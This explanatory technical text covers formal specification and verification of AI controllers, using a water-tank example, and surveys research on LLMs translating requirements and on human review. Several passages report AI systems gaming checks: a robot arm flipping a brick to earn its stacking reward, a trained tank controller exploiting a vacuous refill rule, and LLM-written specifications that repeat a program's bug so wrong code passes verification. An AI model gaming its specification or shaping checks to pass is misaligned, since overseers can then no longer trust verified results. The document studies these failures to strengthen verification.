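#### Bounds on probability

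If demand is random and no controller can rule out a shortage, the specification can limit its probability. Write P for probability, and suppose that the operator will tolerate one chance in a thousand of leaving the limits during a year of 8,760 hourly steps:

P (the level leaves 1 to 9 within 8,760 steps) ≤ 0.001

Dalrymple's plan for the ARIA programme gives the general form of a typical claim: if one condition is true of the system at one time, the probability that another is true at a later time lies within a stated range. Such a bound is of little use without a stated time period, because even a tiny hourly probability of violation adds up over a year. The bound also ignores the size and duration of a violation, so a minute at 0.99 counts as much as a week with an empty tank.

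The position of the probability in a requirement can change its meaning. Suppose an engineer writes that, with probability at least 0.9, every pipe burst during the year leads to a closed valve. If only one year in twenty has a burst, a valve that never works satisfies this requirement, because no pipe bursts in 95% of years. Mavridou and colleagues therefore put the probability after the condition, so that whenever a pipe bursts, with probability at least 0.9 the valve shuts in time. They also warn against attaching a probability to a bare true-or-false response, since its probability can only be 0 or 1.

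One requirement for the dressing robot is that, when a collision threatens, it must detect it "immediately" with probability at least 0.9. In the formula that FRET produces, "immediately" means at the same step. At that step the robot either has detected the collision or has not, so the probability is either 1 or 0. The formula therefore requires detection every time, which is stricter than the expert intended. If the requirement allowed one step for detection, the formula would require a detection probability of at least 0.9, as the wording suggests.

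#### Contracts

A contract pairs an assumption about the surroundings with a guarantee about the system. The proof for the tank in effect established the contract

G (0.2 ≤ d ≤ 0.6) → G (1 ≤ x ≤ 9)

Contracts make responsibilities clear, and engineers can combine them using assume-guarantee reasoning. Farrell and colleagues describe how requirements written in FRET can be translated into contracts for a model checker or into runtime monitors.

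This contract has a loophole, though. If demand reaches 0.7 for one hour in December, the assumption is false for the whole year, and even a controller that let the tank run dry in March fulfils the contract. A better version requires the level to stay within its limits for as long as demand has stayed within its range. An assumption that can never be true is worse, because every controller then fulfils the contract. This happens if someone swaps the two figures and writes that demand is at least 0.6 and at most 0.2. The assumption should also concern only things that the controller cannot influence. If the contract assumes that the pump motor is cool, a controller that overheats the motor no longer has to meet the requirements.

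#### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's plan proposes a form that compares two courses of events. It limits the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would not have been harmed had the AI done nothing. For the tank, it could read

P (shortage with the controller, and no shortage without it) ≤ 0.001

Both halves of the requirement refer to the same sequence of demands. Ordinary temporal logic cannot express this requirement, because each of its formulas describes one run at a time. Dalrymple's plan therefore calls for an extended specification language. The advantage of this form is that a controller does not fail the requirement because of a drought that no controller could have prevented.

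Which shortages and spills count as harm caused by the controller depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means leaving the pump off, a tank that starts at 5 falls below 1 by the 21st step even at the lowest demand. Every shortage from then on would have happened anyway, so a controller that never pumps causes no harm by this definition. The controller does cause every spill, because a tank with its pump off never overflows. If "doing nothing" means leaving the old controller in charge, which never lets the tank run dry at ordinary demand, the new controller also causes every shortage at ordinary demand. The operator therefore has to define "doing nothing" in the specification.

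This form also needs a model that can predict what would have happened otherwise. That is easy when demand does not depend on what the pump does, but difficult when people react, for instance by filling their bathtubs after a warning. "Harm" also needs a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues point to formal definitions of harm and causation by Joseph Halpern and others, but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. A definition of harm for one particular use can be simple. For the tank, it can be an hour without water.

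### Ranking requirements and resolving conflicts

The tank's operator also wants to save electricity, keep a reserve for fires and avoid wearing out the pump. Engineers usually treat safety limits as conditions that every acceptable controller must meet, and use performance goals to choose among those that do.

The main alternative is to combine all the requirements in a weighted sum, which can trade safety away without anyone noticing. Suppose the operator counts an hour without water as a cost of £500, and a controller can save £10 of electricity a day by keeping the tank nearly empty. That controller scores better as long as the tank is dry for less than one hour in every 50 days. If nobody would accept that trade, keeping water in the tank should be a separate limit rather than a term in the sum.

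A strict ranking can go wrong in the opposite direction. If maximising the safety margin comes first and minimising cost second, cost never matters, because a slightly larger margin is preferred at any cost. It works better to require a sufficient margin, such as a robustness of at least 0.5, and then minimise cost.

Sometimes no controller can satisfy every requirement. The fire brigade may want the tank's level always to be at least 6, while the water-quality officer wants it to fall below 5 once a day so that stale water leaves. The town then has to rank the two requirements or limit one of them, for example by letting the level drop below 6 between two and four in the morning.

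Other conflicts depend on the surroundings. If demand can reach 1.2 at any time, no controller can guarantee that "the level never falls below 1". The requirement is still not contradictory, because it could hold if the town used little water. Engineers call a set of requirements realisable if some controller can satisfy all of them whatever the surroundings do. Programs can search for violations of this condition before anyone builds a controller.

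Chakraborty and colleagues ran such a search on the dressing robot. One rule required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Another required it to use a second channel besides speech before confirming an incomplete command. The rules conflict when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete. They also found that the requirements hardly described the robot's initial state. The search ran out of time on several groups of requirements and ignored all probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a new wording for the conflicting rule but do not report whether it removes every conflict.

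When groups want different things, developers can require the controller to meet several specifications, or work with a distribution over specifications, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Averaging over a distribution can hide the fact that one group's requirement is never met. If one version of a requirement has a weight of 95% and another has 5%, a controller that always meets the first and always violates the second has an average violation probability of only 5%. Dalrymple also planned for tools that would propose quantitative bargains between the objectives of different groups. Such tools can show how much each group gives up in a compromise, but who may set the acceptable level of risk is a political matter.

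### Translating requirements with language models

Much of this writing is still manual. Under ARIA's 2024 call for applications, the first teams were to draft specifications by hand, starting with simple test problems and moving up to hard ones, with AI help left for a later phase. A language model that turned plain requirements into correct formulas would save experts much time. Early systems such as nl2spec and NL2TL, both from 2023, showed that language models could translate short sentences such as "Once red, the light cannot become green next," but engineering documents are harder to translate.

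Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, worked with 79 real requirements for software that turns a lost satellite back towards the Sun. Experts could express 76 of them in temporal logic. The language model GPT-4o translated 27 of the 76 correctly from the text alone, and 46 when used through nl2spec. Ma and colleagues then added a dictionary that linked the engineers' phrases to variables in the software, and a set of sentence templates much like FRET's. The model now only rewrote each requirement as a template sentence, and fixed rules turned that sentence into a formula. This method produced 67 correct formulas, compared with 53 without the dictionary and 41 without the templates.

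One requirement illustrates what the aids achieve. A satellite that has lost its navigation signal for more than 12.8 seconds in a certain mode must switch to its star tracker immediately. The full system found the right variables and required the switch at the same step. The formula from nl2spec omitted the 12.8 seconds and required only that the switch happen eventually, with no deadline. GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared, but a newer model would also be unable to tell from the text alone which variable holds the timer. The dictionary took work to build. Ma and colleagues compiled it from eight earlier projects, and aerospace engineers checked and corrected it.

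Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested newer models without such aids. They gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time on its first attempt, and the weakest 63%. The most common faults were omitting part of the requirement (32 cases) and choosing basic statements badly (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement.

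Only 17% of attempts at the hardest requirement were right, though it was short. It allowed an operator to override a system by hand except under two named conditions. A typical wrong formula stated that if neither condition holds, the override is available. That is true, but it leaves out the main point of the requirement, which is that the override is forbidden when either condition holds. An "if … then" formula imposes no constraint when its "if" part is false.

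Requirements for physical equipment also include numbers and units. Ye and colleagues built a dataset of 28,880 requirements for cars, aircraft, power systems and other equipment, written in English and Chinese and each paired with a formula in signal temporal logic. They also trained a small model that calls a calculator for durations and unit conversions. When people judged the answers for 100 English requirements, the small model and Claude Opus 4.7 were each right on 53, and DeepSeek-V4 on 50. On about 200 requirements that people wrote without templates, the three models scored between 51% and 54%.

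Ye and colleagues also examined 75 wrong answers from GPT-5.4. In 40% of them, the model had treated a state as an event. For example, it turned "If the current surges past 75 amperes" into a rule that applied at the instant the current crossed 75 ("upon") instead of for as long as it was above 75 ("whenever"). About a third of the answers contained a wrong number or unit, and about a third contained a wrong signal name.

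Their own model sometimes put a bracket in the wrong place. For the tank, the equivalent mistake would be

G (1 ≤ x ≤ 9) ∧ (x < 2 → F[0,5] x ≥ 3)

where ∧ means "and". The deadline now stands outside the G, so it applies only at the first step. A tank that starts at 5 has met it for good, and may later stay at 1.5 for months.

These figures depend on answer keys that contain mistakes. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a robot's gripper must stay within 5 centimetres of a target, but the key allows it only 5 millimetres in each direction. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) audited four older collections and found worse problems. In one collection, 76% of the test questions also appeared in the training data. Many other sentences were ambiguous. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B" may or may not forbid an earlier visit to B. The keys always used the lenient reading,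 which favoured systems that had learned the key writers' habits.

Saha and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences from two collections and tried a different method. Several language models each propose a formula, and a program converts the formulas into automata, simple machines that accept or reject a sequence of events. The program then subtracts one automaton from another to find concrete sequences on which the formulas disagree. For example, the correct and the misplaced version of the tank's deadline disagree when the tank starts at 5, falls to 1.5 and stays there. Another language model judges which sequences fit the requirement, and the first models revise their formulas. The method was right in 96% and 100% of cases on the two collections. Simple prompting with a few examples reached 93% and 97%, so most of the success came from clear sentences.

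Virginia's driving laws are a more realistic test. They average 273 words, against 9 for the sentences in the comparable older collection. At the first attempt, the four formulas proposed for each text were equivalent to one another for 87% of the short sentences but only 25% of the laws. After revision, Saha and colleagues took the shortest sequence that each formula forbade and asked people whether the law forbade it too. The answer was yes for 89 of 106 laws. This check can expose a wrong formula, but passing it does not prove that a formula is right. For example, "The level never exceeds 9" omits the tank's lower limit but would still pass, because a level of 9.5, which it forbids, does violate the tank's limits.

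The stronger models released since these experiments will probably score higher, but a specification is correct only if all its formulas are. If each formula has an 88% chance of being right, the share that Ma and colleagues reached, and the errors are independent, a set of 20 has only about an 8% chance of being free of mistakes. At 99% per formula, that chance is 82%. Language models are therefore already useful for drafting formulas, as long as somebody checks each one.

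### Learning specifications from records

Engineers can also skip the text and derive a specification from recorded behaviour, which they call specification mining. The usual method starts with a template that has gaps, such as "the level never falls below a". A program then looks for the strictest value that fits every record. If the lowest level in last year's log is 2.3, it returns

G (x ≥ 2.3)

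With richer templates, a program can find how quickly operators refill the tank or which valve they always open first. This is valuable for old equipment that nobody documented, and it reveals habits that experienced operators follow without thinking of them as rules.

But a log records what people did, and a specification should state what is acceptable. The outlet pipe works well at 1.5, so the mined limit of 2.3 would reject a better controller because it uses more of the tank. If operators have always pumped at night because of a cheap tariff that ended years ago, the rule "never pump by day" will still fit the log. Mining can also make a rule too weak. If the level twice fell to 0.8 and nobody complained, the mined rule will allow 0.8, even if the town avoided problems only by luck.

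Records of failures help because they show values that the rule must exclude. If air entered the pipe at 0.9 and the pipe worked normally at 1.4, the true limit lies between the two. But such records are scarce because good equipment rarely fails, and a log with no fires in it can't be used to work out how much water a fire needs.

People also carry past practice into the specifications they write by hand. The dressing robot's 30-second limit came from what had worked in a laboratory, and a frail patient at home may need a different one. It is safest to treat mined rules as questions. When a program finds that the level has never been below 2.3, an engineer can ask the operators why. The reason may be a forgotten hazard or an expired tariff.

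## Checking that a specification says what people meant

Suppose the engineer forgets the tank's lower limit and writes only

G (x ≤ 9)

A controller that never switches the pump on lets the tank run dry, but it still satisfies this formula. A verifier can give a correct one-line proof of this, because the level only falls while the pump is off.

A later proof or runtime check that uses the same formula will not catch the omission. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". This is her judgement rather than a count. But mistakes in specifications will probably make up a growing share of the remaining risk as AI takes over the search for proofs. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people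 need to audit these most carefully.

Engineers can check a controller's specification only against what somebody wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person may expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and another 1, 3, 4, and both results fit the request. Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean turning such wishes into statements that a program can check, from a few test cases to a full specification.

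### When AI writes both the specification and the proof

If one AI model writes the controller, the formula and the proof, the same misunderstanding can affect all three and leave them consistent with one another. The model may also write the formula to match the controller. For example, after reading a controller that lets the tank level fall to 0.8, it may write G (x ≥ 0.8), and the proof will succeed.

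Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens in ordinary software. They collected 1,403 short, human-written programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. Three language models were given each program and the task it was meant to solve, and wrote a specification without being told whether the program was right. A verifier then checked the program against the specification. A wrong program fails this check if the specification is faithful.

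The models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the other specifications had syntax errors or failed the check for other reasons, so the wrong program did not pass. But across the three models, the verifier passed a wrong program 185 times. In 111 cases the specification repeated the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose it.

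With GPT-5.5, 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the wrong ones passed. If half of all programs are wrong, about 13% of those that pass are wrong. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, 15% of the correct programs and 9% of the wrong ones passed, so on the same assumption about 39% of the passing programs would be wrong. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the models might do better with it on.

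Having the models work out what the task requires before they look at the program raised the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Letting them revise their specifications as well raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without. A failed check may mean that the specification needs repair or that it has exposed a bug in the program, so a model that keeps revising until the proof succeeds will erase specifications that correctly exposed bugs.

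### Four automatic checks

Programs can find some mistakes in a specification without knowing what anyone wanted. A consistency check looks for a behaviour that satisfies all the requirements at once. Suppose the pump has to be on at the first step and stay on until someone switches it off. With p for "the pump is on", the correct formula is p ∧ (p U ¬p), where ¬ means "not". An engineer might instead write

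p ∧ (G p U ¬p)

The extra G requires the pump to stay on for ever, but the U requires it to go off at some point, so no behaviour satisfies the formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that some people added a G in this way. Programs can detect such contradictions, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for formulas with time limits. A tableau splits the requirements into cases, follows each case forward in time and reports a contradiction if every case fails.

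Requirements can be consistent and still be impossible for the equipment to meet. For example, "the level is 1.2 now and at least 3 at the next step" is consistent, but the tank's level can rise by at most 0.8 per step. A realisability check uses the world model to find out whether any controller can meet the requirements. One method treats the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) uses this method for machines that share control with people, with the person as the other player.

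A program can solve the game by working backwards from the losing states. If demand can reach 1.2, more than the pump can supply, the program first marks levels below 1 as lost, then levels below 1.2, then 1.4, and so on until the lost region covers every level below 9. If demand never exceeds 0.6, the region does not grow, because pumping 0.6 stops the level from falling. The operator cannot shorten the refill deadline from five steps to four if the tank may start at 1.2, because with demand at 0.6, full pumping brings the level only to 2.8 in four steps, short of the required 3.

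A vacuity check finds requirements that are true for a trivial reason. Suppose someone misplaces a decimal point in the deadline:

G (x < 0.2 → F[0,5] x ≥ 3)

The level never falls below 1 under a controller that respects the limits, so the "if" part of the refill requirement is never true and every such controller passes. To detect this, a program replaces "x ≥ 3" with an impossible condition and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the requirement had no effect. This is sometimes harmless, since a rule for emergencies should rarely apply, but an engineer should look at each case.

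In mutation testing, an engineer introduces a fault on purpose to check whether the specification rules it out. For example, the engineer could alter the controller that pumps 0.6 when the level is below 5 and 0.2 otherwise. If 0.6 is changed to 0.5, the level can fall by 0.1 a step, and the controller fails the check against the limits of 1 and 9. If the switching point is changed from 5 to 1.4 instead, the controller passes, but the tank then spends most of its time between 1 and 1.8, with almost no water for a fire. The formula is correct for what it covers, but the operator forgot to require a reserve.

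Lahiri describes a version that needs no controller and starts from examples of correct behaviour. A specification is sound on these examples if it accepts all of them, and its completeness is the share of altered examples that it rejects. For instance, an engineer could take a log of a good day and make three altered copies: one with a reading of 0.7, one with a reading of 9.4, and one in which the level stays at 1.5 all day. The limits reject the first two but accept the third, so their completeness is two-thirds. This score is useful only if the alterations resemble mistakes that people or machines make.

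This method has revealed a mistake by expert reviewers, who had labelled an AI-written specification as "strong". The specification was for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repeats, but it didn't require the result to include all the common elements, so an empty result would always satisfy it.

### How well people read specifications

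Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can judge a specification by reading it. The participants were 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 specifications, written in signal temporal logic for a game of capture the flag on a grid, and a starting map for each specification. For each one, they had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win the game, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

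On average, people were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so approving every one would have scored about 50%. More often than not, people were right about valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. An operator reading "the level never exceeds 9" could likewise picture a well-run tank, see that it satisfies the formula, and approve the formula.

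Participants did about equally well whether the specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees, so the symbols were probably not the main obstacle, though people preferred the English. Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Hurley and colleagues tried to help readers by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants only had to decide whether a specification was valid, so guessing would have been right half the time. One group only read the specifications. The other two also had to draw paths for the player before answering, either three winning paths to call a specification valid or one losing path to call it invalid. In one of these groups, a program checked that each path satisfied the specification. The group that only read was right 62% of the time, and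 the groups that drew paths were right 66% and 67% of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and drawing roughly doubled the time people took.

Part of the reason may be that people can learn little from three winning paths about whether a losing one exists. People also misread what the specifications allowed. In the group that had no program to check its paths, 34% of the paths drawn broke the specification.

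Both experiments used an artificial game and many beginners. An engineer reading a specification for her own water tank should do better. But the first study's specifications contained at most 49 symbols, and a real controller needs many such formulas.

Greenman and colleagues used smaller tasks to find out which parts of linear temporal logic people misunderstand. In three rounds of surveys, participants translated short formulas into English and wrote formulas for English sentences.

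| Participants | Wrong when turning formulas into English | Wrong when turning English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". In the tank example, this would make the refill deadline apply only at the first step. When reading formulas, students had the most trouble with "until". The formula p U (x ≥ 5) means that the pump stays on until the level reaches 5, and that the level will reach 5. About half of the 57 students missed the second part in at least one answer. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, based on this research, that gives learners exercises on the operators.

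In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated AI-written specifications about as highly as reference ones for clarity and for capturing what a program does. But ratings are weak evidence, because confidence had little to do with accuracy in the capture-the-flag study. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) plans a better test, with comprehension questions about specifications in two formal languages. One specification contains a deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory instead of from the text.

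### Reviewing examples

Judging one run of the tank is much easier than judging every run a formula allows. The operator could look at one run in which the level stays at 1.05 for a week and another in which it dips to 0.95 for one step. The limits accept the first run and reject the second. If the operator would do the opposite, the limits are wrong about both runs.

One run barely satisfies the specification and the other barely violates it, with robustness scores of 0.05 and −0.05. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating runs that only just satisfy a specification, because these are the most likely to meet the requirements but defeat their purpose. Random samples mostly show a tank in the middle of its range, which nobody would object to.

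Examples also help users choose between several drafts. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) built a tool called PICK, which compares candidate formulas much as Saha and colleagues' method does, but asks the user, instead of a language model, to judge cases where the formulas give different results. Each answer eliminates candidates. For the refill deadline, a level that stays at 1.9 for six steps separates "whenever the level is below 2" from "whenever the level is below 1.8". In experiments, judging cases worked significantly better than reading the formulas. It also helped reveal when none of the candidates was right, which matters because a user who must choose from a list may settle for the least bad option.

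Lahiri reports a similar result for ordinary programs. The tool TiCoder finds inputs for which several AI-written programs give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the gain is far larger than the gain from having people draw their own paths. One likely reason is that TiCoder chose the cases, so people did not have to think of the awkward ones themselves.

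Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, start without a draft. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size, sometimes millions of them, and has the user accept or reject runs on which two of the remaining formulas disagree. It can also have the user identify the kind of error, such as a missing event or a wrong order, and then the events involved. In one example, a delivery robot had to deliver each object before picking up the next. The program found the right formula after 16 accept-or-reject answers with a hint from the user, and after 20 without one.

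Across 36 target formulas, the program needed ten initial runs and, on average, fewer than seven more. But the user was a simulation that never misjudged a run. The program discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer eliminates the right formula. If a person misjudges one run in twenty, independently each time, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 answers is about 56%.

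Examples cannot always establish that a specification says what people meant. A long enough run separates "eventually" from any particular deadline, as *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* illustrates, but no finite set of finite runs separates it from every deadline, because some deadline is always longer than the longest run. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) reports a similar problem in practice, when people taught a robot to set a table by demonstrating the task and judging its attempts. The robot set the table correctly in every test, but the median similarity between the formula it learned and the intended one was only 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

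A failed proof can supply examples too. When the controller that pumps 0.6 when the level is below 5 fails the refill deadline, the verifier can return a counterexample, a run in which demand stays at 0.6 and the level stays at 1.5. The engineer then has to decide whether to change the controller, the model or the deadline. The cause of a failure may be hard to see in a long run with many variables. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) computes which events were enough to cause the verdict and which would have to change to reverse it. But a specification that is too weak produces no counterexamples, so reviewers also need to see runs that pass.

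Domain experts can supply information that no generated run contains, if someone asks them specific questions. Asking "Is this specification right?" makes it easy to just say yes. Asking "What should the pump do while divers are cleaning the tank?" may reveal a missing operating mode, and asking "If you had to break one limit for an hour, which would it be?" makes the expert rank one requirement below another.

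ARIA is funding tools to support this kind of review. Its February 2025 call for proposals offered £14.2 million for interfaces, and the software behind them, that would let people write models and specifications with AI assistants, inspect sample runs, and revise a specification after a counterexample. In a 2026 plan, Ammann adds that the interfaces should reveal hidden assumptions and help people state knowledge they have never put into words.

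Under the call, the interfaces are judged by reviews from the programme's other teams. The capture-the-flag players preferred English but did no better with it, so reviews that can show whether a tool is pleasant and relevant cannot show whether it helps people find mistakes. ARIA could test this by planting errors in real specifications and counting how many reviewers find with and without the tool.

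### Meeting the letter of a specification

Gaps in a specification are more dangerous when the controller is trained, because training searches for whatever scores well, including behaviour that no person would think of. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind described such a case in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down on the table, which raised the underside about as high as stacking would have.

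The team had written the goal as a numerical reward, but a formula requiring the underside to reach that height would have had the same flaw, even with a correct proof that the arm satisfied it. The formula would have passed both a consistency check and a realisability check, since the arm could meet it. Mutation could have exposed the flaw if someone had thought to include an upside-down brick among the altered results. It would have been more dependable to have a program find the easiest way to satisfy the formula and then show the result to a person, who would have seen the mistake at once.

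A similar trick works on the tank. Suppose pumping water into a fuller tank takes more electricity, and training rewards a controller for saving electricity while it meets the limits and the refill deadline. The controller may learn to pump 0.6 when the level is below 2.4 and 0.2 otherwise. Once the level is between 2 and 2.8, it stays there and never falls below 2, so the controller never has to refill the tank to 3. A vacuity check on the finished controller would reveal this, because the proof still succeeds when the refill target is replaced with an impossible one. The low level matters because a fire that draws 1.2 a step can take this tank from 2 to 0.8 in two steps.

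A good way to look for such gaps, found by one of Hurley and colleagues' participants, is to imagine that the robot is trying to get caught. A program can do this systematically by searching for the worst run that the specification allows, once someone defines "worst". If the operator defines "worst" as the smallest reserve of water and the specification contains only the limits, the program returns a run in which the tank stays at exactly 1 all year. Adding the refill deadline rules out that run but still allows the tank to stay at exactly 2.

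## Proving that a controller meets its specification

When the tank stands at level x, the next level will be x + u − d, and the controller has to choose the pumping u before anyone knows the demand d. If the town draws 0.6, the level stays at 1 or above only if u is at least 1.6 − x. If the town draws 0.2, the level stays at 9 or below only if u is at most 9.2 − x. Any other demand is less dangerous than one of these two, so the tank is safe for the next step whenever

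1.6 − x ≤ u ≤ 9.2 − x

The pump can always follow this rule. At level 1 it must deliver at least 0.6, and it can deliver up to 1. At level 9 it must deliver no more than 0.2, and it can stop completely. So if the controller follows the rule, a tank that starts between 1 and 9 stays in that range. Engineers call such a set of states an invariant, because the system never leaves it once inside. The proof covers only one step, but that is enough because each step ends between 1 and 9, where the same proof applies to the next step.

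Now put a small neural network in charge of the pump:

u = min(1, max(0, 2 − 0.25x))

The network has two ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. The first computes max(0, 2 − 0.25x), the second computes max(0, 1 − 0.25x), and the network outputs the first value minus the second. The first neuron outputs zero once x reaches 8 and the second once x reaches 4, so there are three cases to check.

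| Level x | Pumping u | 1.6 − x is at most | 9.2 − x is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 to 8 | between 0 and 1 | −2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | −6.4 | 0.2 |

In every row, u lies between the two limits, so the network always satisfies the rule. It also meets the refill deadline, because it pumps 1 whenever the level is below 3.

A real controller may have hundreds of neurons and regulate a dozen physical quantities. At that size, engineers need programs to find the invariant and check each case.

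### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that describes an invariant. The engineer supplies the model, the controller, the starting states and the unsafe states. A program searches for a B that is zero or less at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and can never go from zero or less to positive. For the tank, B = (x − 1)(x − 9) works, since it is positive exactly when the level is outside its limits.

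With two quantities, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is usually a curve. Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed v, with a gap g left and brakes that slow it at rate b. Take

B = v² − 2bg

While the car brakes fully, v² and 2bg fall at the same rate, so B stays constant. B is positive if the car reaches the wall while still moving, so a car that starts to brake when B is zero or less stops in time.

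A program can search for such functions by starting from a polynomial with unknown coefficients and trying to write each condition as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 4x + 5 is never negative because it equals (x − 2)² + 1. The search becomes too large when there are many variables. A polynomial of degree 6 has 28 coefficients in two variables and 18,564 in twelve.

A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, because a polynomial of higher degree might work. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that some polynomial certificate exists whenever a system is safe by some margin. The theorem applies over a limited time to systems with random disturbances in every direction. The paper leaves scalable ways of finding the polynomial to future work. Researchers also train neural networks to serve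 as certificates. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a certificate and a controller together for randomly disturbed systems, but the method is practical only up to about five dimensions.

The usual way to prove that a system settles at a target is to find a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system gets there. If the town's demand is always 0.4, the target is a level of 6.4, where the tank's network pumps exactly that much. The distance from 6.4 is then a Lyapunov function, because it shrinks by a quarter each step when the level is between 4 and 8, and by at least 0.4 when the level is outside that range.

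If demand varies, it can move the level away from 6.4 by up to 0.2 a step, so the distance no longer falls to zero. But whenever the distance is more than 0.8, the network moves the level back by more than demand can move it away. The level therefore drifts towards the band from 5.6 to 7.2, which assures the operator of a reserve that the limits of 1 and 9 don't guarantee. In general, a Lyapunov function does not rule out unsafe states on the way to the target. To rule them out, the engineer also has to find a threshold such that the function is below it wherever the system can start and above it in every unsafe state.

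### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a set of states forward in time. The engineer supplies the model, the controller, a set of starting states and a time limit. For each time step, the program computes a set that contains every state the system could be in. The system is safe up to the time limit if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

Suppose the tank's level x starts anywhere between 5 and 7.5. In this range the network pumps 2 − 0.25x, so the next level is 0.75x + 2 − d, which lies between 5.15 and 7.425. These values all fall inside the starting range, so the program can stop after one step, having proved that the level stays between 5 and 7.5 for all time. The computed sets seldom fit inside an earlier one like this, and when they don't, the guarantee holds only up to the time limit.

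A cruder program would simply combine the extremes of the two ranges, with x between 5 and 7.5 and u between 0.125 and 0.75. It would put the next level between 4.525 and 8.05, which is too wide because the network pumps least when the tank is fullest. The error grows with each step. By the third step the computed range extends to 9.5, so the program reports a possible spill, although none can happen.

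Better tools use shapes or polynomials that keep track of how the quantities depend on one another. Their sets can still grow if the equations are strongly nonlinear or the controller acts very often. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes helps, but halving the range of each of twelve quantities just once gives 4,096 boxes.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

The leading tools for checking a network on its own combine bound propagation with branching. The user supplies the network, a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. Bound propagation uses the input ranges to compute bounds layer by layer, ending with the outputs. If those bounds are too loose to settle whether the condition holds, the tool branches by splitting an input range or treating a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately, then tries each part again. It also searches for counterexamples, so it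 ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

For the tank's network, the rule requires x + u to be between 1.6 and 9.2. Over the whole range from 1 to 9, the program can bound u only between 0 and 1, so x + u might be as low as 1, and the program halves the range. From 1 to 5, the network pumps at least 0.75, so x + u is between 1.75 and 6 and the rule holds. From 5 to 9, x + u might be as high as 9.75, so the program halves that range, and then halves the part from 7 to 9 again. This gives four pieces instead of the three in the table, but the program chooses the cuts automatically.

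The best tools replace simple ranges with sloping lines, which give tighter bounds, and process pieces in parallel on graphics processors. But each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so no known method is fast on every network. These tools also don't model the water, so the rule relating u to x has to come from a separate argument.

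### Bounding the probability of failure

If the specification allows a small probability of failure, a certificate can show that the actual probability is within that limit. The certificate is again a function V of the state. V is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and rises on average by at most c per step from any safe state. If c is zero, V does not rise on average and is called a supermartingale.

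Imagine very many runs of the system, and freeze each run when it first reaches an unsafe state. All runs start with the same value of V, and the average rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most V(start) + cT. Suppose that a fraction p of the runs has failed by then. Each failed run has a V of at least 1 and no other run has a negative V, so the average is at least p. Therefore

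p ≤ V(start) + cT

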